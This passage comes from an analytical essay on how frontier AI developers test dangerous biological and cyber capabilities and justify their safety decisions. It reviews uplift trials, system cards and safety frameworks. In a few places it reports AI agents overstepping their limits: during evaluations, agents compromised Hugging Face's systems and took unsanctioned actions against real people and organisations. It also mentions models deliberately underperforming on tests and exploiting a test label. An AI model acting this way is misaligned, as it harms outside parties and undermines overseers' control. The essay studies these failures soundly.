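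The trial also did not cover models newer than Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received on 18 August 2025, four days before the trial ended. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, people may become better at using them, and tools that automate laboratory work may reduce the need for manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

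In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or set anything up. The DNA task was simpler than usual, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. The 5.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often a novice with a model could make a dangerous virus. People with better models and more patience might succeed more often, but the trial left out obstacles that would stop many of them before they began.

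### Better answers without better results

The same generation of models made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices difficult questions and problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Results from experts working without AI were available for four of the eight sets of tasks, and novices with models beat the experts on three of those four.

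Hong and colleagues' results suggest that it would be premature to conclude from Zhang and colleagues' results that a bottleneck had gone, even if a developer had set expert performance as its threshold. Knowing what to do was one constraint, and models weakened it, but novices still had to keep cells alive and assemble DNA correctly. The two studies used different tasks, participants and measures, so the contrast between 4.16 and 0.79 doesn't measure the gap between answering questions and doing lab work. Zhang and colleagues also had only 57 participants, ten in one group and 47 in the other.

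CSIS cites another result of this kind, in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the figure can make the effect sound larger than it is. If half the people without a model had succeeded, about 82% of those with one would have, which is 1.6 times the success rate. The participants also only had to write the plan, not carry it out.

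In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. The novices either didn't ask for the best answers or didn't recognise them. A test of the model alone would therefore have overstated what these novices achieved with it.

### Measuring uplift

The uplift of a model is easiest to compare across studies as a ratio. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as

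U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it.

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and the main result of the laboratory trial corresponds to 0.79. The paper argues for a method and reports no trial of its own. It recommends testing people without the model, the model alone, and people with the model, so that researchers can tell whether the person contributed anything. To measure that contribution, they would divide the performance of people with the model by that of the person or the model alone, whichever is better. For many tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study, this second ratio would be below 1 even though the uplift was large.

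Vaccaro and colleagues also collected nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks, mostly in biology. Five gave uplift ratios, which ranged from 0.94 to 2.5. The other four gave no ratio and reported no significant effect. Four of the nine didn't state how many people took part, and one had only eight people in each group.

Such small evaluations give unstable results. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a statistically significant uplift of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. A later Anthropic report gave the same model an uplift of 1.5, which was not significant, on a task that the survey describes in the same words. The participants, the exact instructions or chance could account for the difference. A developer that required extra safeguards above an uplift of 2 would have reached opposite decisions from the two figures.

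The ratio is also weak when few people succeed without help. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they didn't have. In a small trial, an infinite U may be due to chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a comparison group of ten has a 60% chance of containing none of them.

They recommend deciding in advance what size of effect would be worrying, such as a fivefold increase, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Researchers who want to claim that a model is safe should then show that its effect lies within acceptable limits, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't establish this. By this standard, the laboratory trial is more informative than its headline result. The interval for its main result has an upper end of 2.62, which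 is fairly good evidence against a fivefold effect for those novices and those models. Whether a smaller effect would be acceptable depends on how many people would try and how much damage each success would do.

All these trials use proxy tasks, since it would be unethical to ask volunteers to build a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing each task by features such as its complexity and the materials it needs, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. They suggest requiring a proxy to explain at least a quarter of the variation in the results, which would leave up to three-quarters unexplained. Researchers could run this check only between safe tasks, so the inference from those to the harmful task would still depend on the kind of argument that Freiesleben and Zezulka call conceptualisation.

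### A network without defenders

Hacking tests can reproduce more of the real task than biology tests can, because the whole attack takes place on computers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. It finished in three of ten attempts, and AISI reports that it completed 22 steps on average.

By May, Anthropic had supplied a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI found that the newer checkpoint finished the attack in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three. It also finished Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on industrial control equipment, in three of ten attempts, which supports AISI's caution about the earlier version's failure there.

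These results are strong even given the large token budgets, but the simulated network made the attack easier in several ways. It had no staff defending it and none of the defensive software that real companies often use. The model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, and it began with access to the network. Of the five steps in the pathway, the test would cover copying the files and perhaps taking the backups, but not choosing a victim, obtaining the login or collecting the ransom.

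A calculation with invented numbers shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose a model would finish the 32 steps in 60% of attempts if there were no defenders, and that defenders would have the same independent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step.

| Chance of being stopped at each step | Chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed | Chance of finishing the attack |
|---|---|---|
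| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 1% | 72% | 43% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

A modest ability to notice intruders would defeat most of these attacks, because the attacker has to avoid notice 32 times. But detection could stop fewer attacks than this suggests. A model with a reason to hide might act more quietly than the tested model, which AISI never penalised for noise, and real security staff may notice an alarm hours too late. The simulation doesn't show which row is most realistic. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how well these capabilities would work against defended, real-world systems, and it plans tests with active defences.

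Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics point to the launch of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks but led to no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is a fair objection to anyone who predicted disaster from the scores alone, but it is weaker evidence that the model couldn't help cause one. Safeguards, a lack of determined attackers or too little time could also explain why nothing happened. Attacks short of a catastrophe might also have gone unnoticed or unattributed.

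In 2026 some tests failed in the opposite way, when activity that should have stayed inside them reached real systems. CSIS recounts that OpenAI assumed its agents were isolated during a hacking evaluation in July, but they compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. AISI expected its agents to use their internet access only for the assigned task, but in ten of 122 runs of one evaluation they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

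## Do developers' reports and official rules match the evidence to the claim?

Developers publish their test results mainly in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. To judge from a system card whether a model is safe to release, a reader needs to know how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities and why the developer concluded from the scores that those abilities are below a dangerous level. In 2025, critics complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often failed to explain either.

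### Strong results and a reassuring conclusion

One of the critics' examples was OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI placed the model below its High level in biology but thought its models were close to reaching that level. The report gave results from four sets of questions about biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On one set, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was nearly saturated, meaning that scores were getting too close to the top to tell strong models apart. The critics said o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three.

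Those results look more like evidence that o3 was dangerous than that it was safe. OpenAI could have argued that novices can't turn good answers into working experiments, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later gave some support to this. But OpenAI didn't make this argument in the report or say what score would have changed its mind. The conclusion may have been right, but a reader could not have reached it from the evidence given. The omission mattered later because OpenAI relied on o3's being below High when it decided to publish the weights of gpt-oss.

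The critics also complained of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models, although Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind at first reported about 0.15 on its own test of AI research, counting a single attempt at each task. The score rose to about 0.72 when it recalculated to allow several attempts.

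### What OpenAI explains now

The reasoning about biology is easier to follow in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI says practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices. It tests this skill with four sets of questions, each with a threshold based on how well experts did.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
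|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. The company therefore treats the model as High, as a precaution, but says further laboratory studies could change this conclusion.

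The tacit knowledge result depends on the adjustment. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and a reader who saw only this raw score of 63% would have wrongly concluded that Astra was below the threshold. The adjusted score of 90% corresponds to 54 correct answers, so OpenAI must have counted 16 refused or evasive answers as correct. Leaving those questions out instead would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

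OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but the adjustment accounts only for refusals. A better prompt or a longer attempt might correct some of the wrong answers, and OpenAI describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

So the complaint about missing explanations no longer fully applies to OpenAI's biology tests. The company names the obstacle it is testing, gives thresholds, reports scores with and without refusals, and says what kind of evidence might change its mind. It still has to assume that a model that answers like a good expert would help a novice succeed. The laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that assumption, but if the assumption is wrong, OpenAI's decision is more cautious than it needs to be.

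### Ruling out the level above

The same doubts count against the conclusion about the Critical level in biology. A model reaches that level if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat or completes the whole engineering process without human involvement. OpenAI tests whether a model can predict the results of biological experiments as a proxy for whether it can design new pathogens.

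| What the model predicts | Astra's best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus of bacteria and its host's DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The elicitation was better than a plain question-and-answer test. Astra could run programs, and it could also search the web in the first test and use specialised biology models in the last. For the three lower tests, OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version. None of the scores crossed its threshold, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical.

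OpenAI is ruling out a capability here, and its evidence is fairly thin. It says that the thresholds for three of the tests were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. In the gene therapy test, Astra's score was 88% of the threshold. If the scores are lower bounds, OpenAI also needs a reason to think that better elicitation wouldn't raise them above the thresholds. The tests cover design, but an expert might need a model's help with another part of the work.

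A test that OpenAI is retiring shows how hard low scores can be to interpret. For each problem, the model was given five proteins, exactly one of which would attach to a given target. Astra scored 0%, down from 7.6% for the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Picking one protein at random would be right a fifth of the time, so being unable to identify the right protein doesn't alone explain the zero. OpenAI had not told the model how many proteins would attach, so Astra may have rejected all five or chosen too many, and its score could understate its ability. Some earlier versions of the model learned the number from a label in the test software that contained the words "single_true", which could have made them look more capable than they were.

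SecureBio also tested Astra before its release and found that the helpful-only version narrowly set a new record on a test of evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. One response was the first SecureBio had seen to earn full marks on both criteria, though its reviewers were unsure whether the method would work in practice. The test covers a part of the pathway that the four prediction tests leave out, but the result doesn't show that Astra is Critical.

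### When a developer "cannot rule out" a danger

In cybersecurity, OpenAI has reasoned in the opposite direction. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level, but applied the matching safeguards because it couldn't rule it out. *GPT-5.4 System Card* reports that OpenAI extended this approach in March to GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. OpenAI's tests for the High level included hacking puzzles and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, and by September it had retired both because models had saturated them.

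OpenAI moved just as early with Astra, without waiting for a finished evaluation. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI decided the night before the announcement that it could not rule out Critical, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

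The later tests made the case much stronger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned some of those flaws in training. In one task, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled another and used that. OpenAI then assembled a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, to reduce this problem. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

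Human experts then gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra ran in OpenAI's standard coding scaffold at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. It broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which it broke into after another 12 hours. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

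OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra meets the Critical threshold. Strictly speaking, this claim also goes beyond the evidence, because the definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and the experts tested two targets. Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware. It reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none of the seven hardest, and it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But if OpenAI overestimated Astra, the result is a delayed release and some frustrated customers, which is much easier to put right than an attack on critical systems.

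### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic also uses both kinds of reasoning. Its policy has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and a higher one for new weapons (CB-2). A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In discussing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) says it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, is about as capable as the models that Anthropic already treats as CB-1, so Anthropic treats it the same way and runs filters that block dangerous requests.

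This caution goes back at least to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4. The company released the model with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people acquire biological weapons.

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold. It tested the model without the extra safeguards in its products, so filters can't explain the result. On the tests for new weapons, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also placed below CB-2. Anthropic based its conclusion on the findings of experts who probed the model. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on summaries of papers, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice. Anthropic infers that the model can't substitute for scarce human expertise.

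That is the kind of explanation critics found missing in 2025. But some of the weaknesses support the conclusion better than others. A well-funded team with its own biologists would notice many errors that a novice would miss, and could supply the ideas itself. It might want the model for other work, such as analysing data. The model's poor ideas are therefore good evidence that it can't replace the team's best scientist, but weaker evidence that it can't help her.

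In 2026, Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold from significantly helping people who want to make new weapons to functionally substituting for scarce human expertise. Critics object that the new threshold is harder to reach and leaves out other kinds of help. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

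Anthropic drew the same two conclusions about its earlier Claude Opus 5, and it extends them to smaller models by comparison. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 5.5 is also below CB-2. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, is weaker still, and Anthropic tested its biological abilities only with automated tests. Comparing models this way saves testers' time, but an error about the larger model carries over to the smaller ones. A smaller model can also be better at a particular task. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA, though it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

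Anthropic's reasoning is clearest for AI research. It built a test from real engineering problems that its staff had solved, and estimated that a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. Anthropic also checked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress and did not find one. It reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own. Readers can dispute the 85% threshold, but they can see what results would have counted against Anthropic's conclusion.

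### Who has to prove what

Under a precautionary designation, the burden of proof is on showing that the model is safe, so the developer applies the stricter safeguards if the tests are inconclusive. Ruling out an ability because the model failed the tests reverses that burden in practice, because the developer then applies the stricter safeguards only if somebody finds the ability.

| Decision | Main evidence | If the evidence is unclear |
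|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex is High in cybersecurity | Tests could not exclude it | Treat the model as dangerous |
| Astra may be Critical in cybersecurity (August) | Strong early results and expert opinion | Treat the model as dangerous |
| Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1 | About as capable as earlier models in this category | Treat the model as dangerous |
| Astra is not Critical in biology | Four scores below their thresholds | Don't require the stricter safeguards |
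| Opus 5.5 has not reached CB-2 | Weaknesses that experts found | Don't require the stricter safeguards |

Suppose that after testing, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. The developer would add safeguards if its rule requires them unless the chance is below 5%, but not if its rule requires them only when the chance is above 50%. The test results are the same in both cases, so a report that gives only the results leaves out the rule that determined whether the model got safeguards.

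In biology, both companies are cautious about the lower threshold and use a rule-out for the higher one. They have some reason to, since the abilities at the higher level are rarer and a model is less likely to have them to begin with. But the possible harm is also greater, so a small remaining chance matters more. A rule-out is also harder to support, because failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than passing is that it has one. The tests for the higher level are also the newest, and its thresholds are the least certain.

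A developer's actions can also be more cautious than its conclusions. Anthropic places Opus 5.5 below CB-2 but still restricts access to biological research abilities that could serve good or harmful purposes, so it doesn't rely on the rule-out alone. *Section 2*, an online summary of the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight than before on ruling abilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Such an assessment can take account of safeguards and of who has access, but it involves more judgment, which makes it harder for outsiders to check.

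### The developers' side

Developers have reasonable answers to some of the criticism. Good elicitation takes a lot of time and expert work. Astra's attacks on the browser ran for 41 hours in total under expert supervision, and a laboratory trial with novices can take months. Even the 2025 critics accepted that better elicitation would take more resources, but they thought explaining the results should be easy.

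Some details are also dangerous to publish. OpenAI withheld which products Astra broke into and how the attacks worked, because the flaws may not have been fixed. Publishing the prompts that got the best answers about pathogens would be worse. But a developer can keep such details secret and still publish its threshold, token budget, number of attempts, and reason for thinking that a given score is safe. Outside testers can check some of the withheld details in confidence, as SecureBio and Irregular did with Astra.

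The strongest defense of developers is that they don't rely on the tests alone. Refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on who may use a model can all reduce the harm if a test has missed something. These safeguards make a weak rule-out less dangerous when the model runs on the developer's own servers, but they add no evidence that the rule-out is correct. A developer that chooses lighter safeguards because of a rule-out also can't count on the heavier ones if the rule-out is wrong. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems.

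Test results have now changed what OpenAI does, though some critics doubted in 2025 that they would change what companies did. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, though another reason for the delay was its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.

### What companies have promised

Companies' safety frameworks are supposed to set the rules for the decisions that system cards explain. These policies describe how a company will find and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion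 would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known methods.

The median score for analysing and evaluating risk was 17%. This part covers how much risk a company will accept and which test results should trigger which protections. Stelling and colleagues expect each threshold to include a safety margin and to be supported by an argument that the required protections keep the risk acceptable. They also expect companies to keep checking that their protections work. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them.

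The scores measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. They depend partly on the scorers' judgment, and companies get credit for including a commitment, regardless of its quality. Anthropic has since adopted a new version of its policy, so its 34% applies to an earlier one. Still, if a company's policy doesn't specify what test score would be too high, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has followed the policy.

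### What the rules require

The European Union has gone further on elicitation. The safety chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is for developers of the most capable models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use up-to-date methods that minimise the risk of underestimating what a model can do, such as adjusting its computing budget, scaffold and tools, or fine-tuning it. They also agree to guard against models that deliberately do badly on tests.

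Where misuse is part of the risk, the Code requires elicitation to match what people who might misuse the model could realistically achieve. Elicitation also has to match how the developer expects people to use the model, including its scaffold and tools. That covers products the developer is planning or considering, and known uses of similar models if the developer can't rule out the same use of its own. A developer that sells a model as an agent with internet access therefore couldn't meet the standard by asking it questions in a chat window.

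The Code is less strict here than Barnett and Thiergart, who want testers to be better than attackers rather than equally good. Testers who only match today's attackers could be outmatched by next year's, so they need a safety margin. The Code's requirement is also hard to apply to a model with published weights, because almost anyone could use it in the future.

California's SB-53 instead requires large developers to publish their own frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a framework, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. Developers with precise commitments are easier to fine than those with vague ones, so companies have a reason to stay vague unless regulators also demand precision.

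### Where experts see the problem

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real-world use. On that view, even a developer that explained its reasoning perfectly would still be relying on weak evidence.

More than 100 experts from 13 countries contributed to a list of research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, updating the list agreed there a year earlier. They want better ways to anticipate how attackers will use AI, more uplift studies with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, tests of open-weight models after malicious fine-tuning, and evaluations that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested. They also point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so research won't be enough unless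 companies have stronger incentives to use what is already known. Because prevention can fail, they now give more weight to preparing society for misuse.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for models whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and the products around them. They add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. They sort such problems by cause: scientists may not agree on an answer, AI practice may conflict with established risk management, or organisations may fail to do what everyone agrees they should.

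The complaints about system cards divide in a similar way. Nobody yet knows how to use a biology test score to calculate how much a model would help a novice, or how to calculate how much better next year's scaffolds will be. It is fair to blame developers for writing as if they had those answers, but not for lacking them. Developers need no new science to state a threshold before the test, report the budget and the number of attempts, and list the attackers that the testers tried to match. Ziosi and colleagues would count failures to take such agreed steps as shortcomings in implementation, which companies could correct in their next system card.
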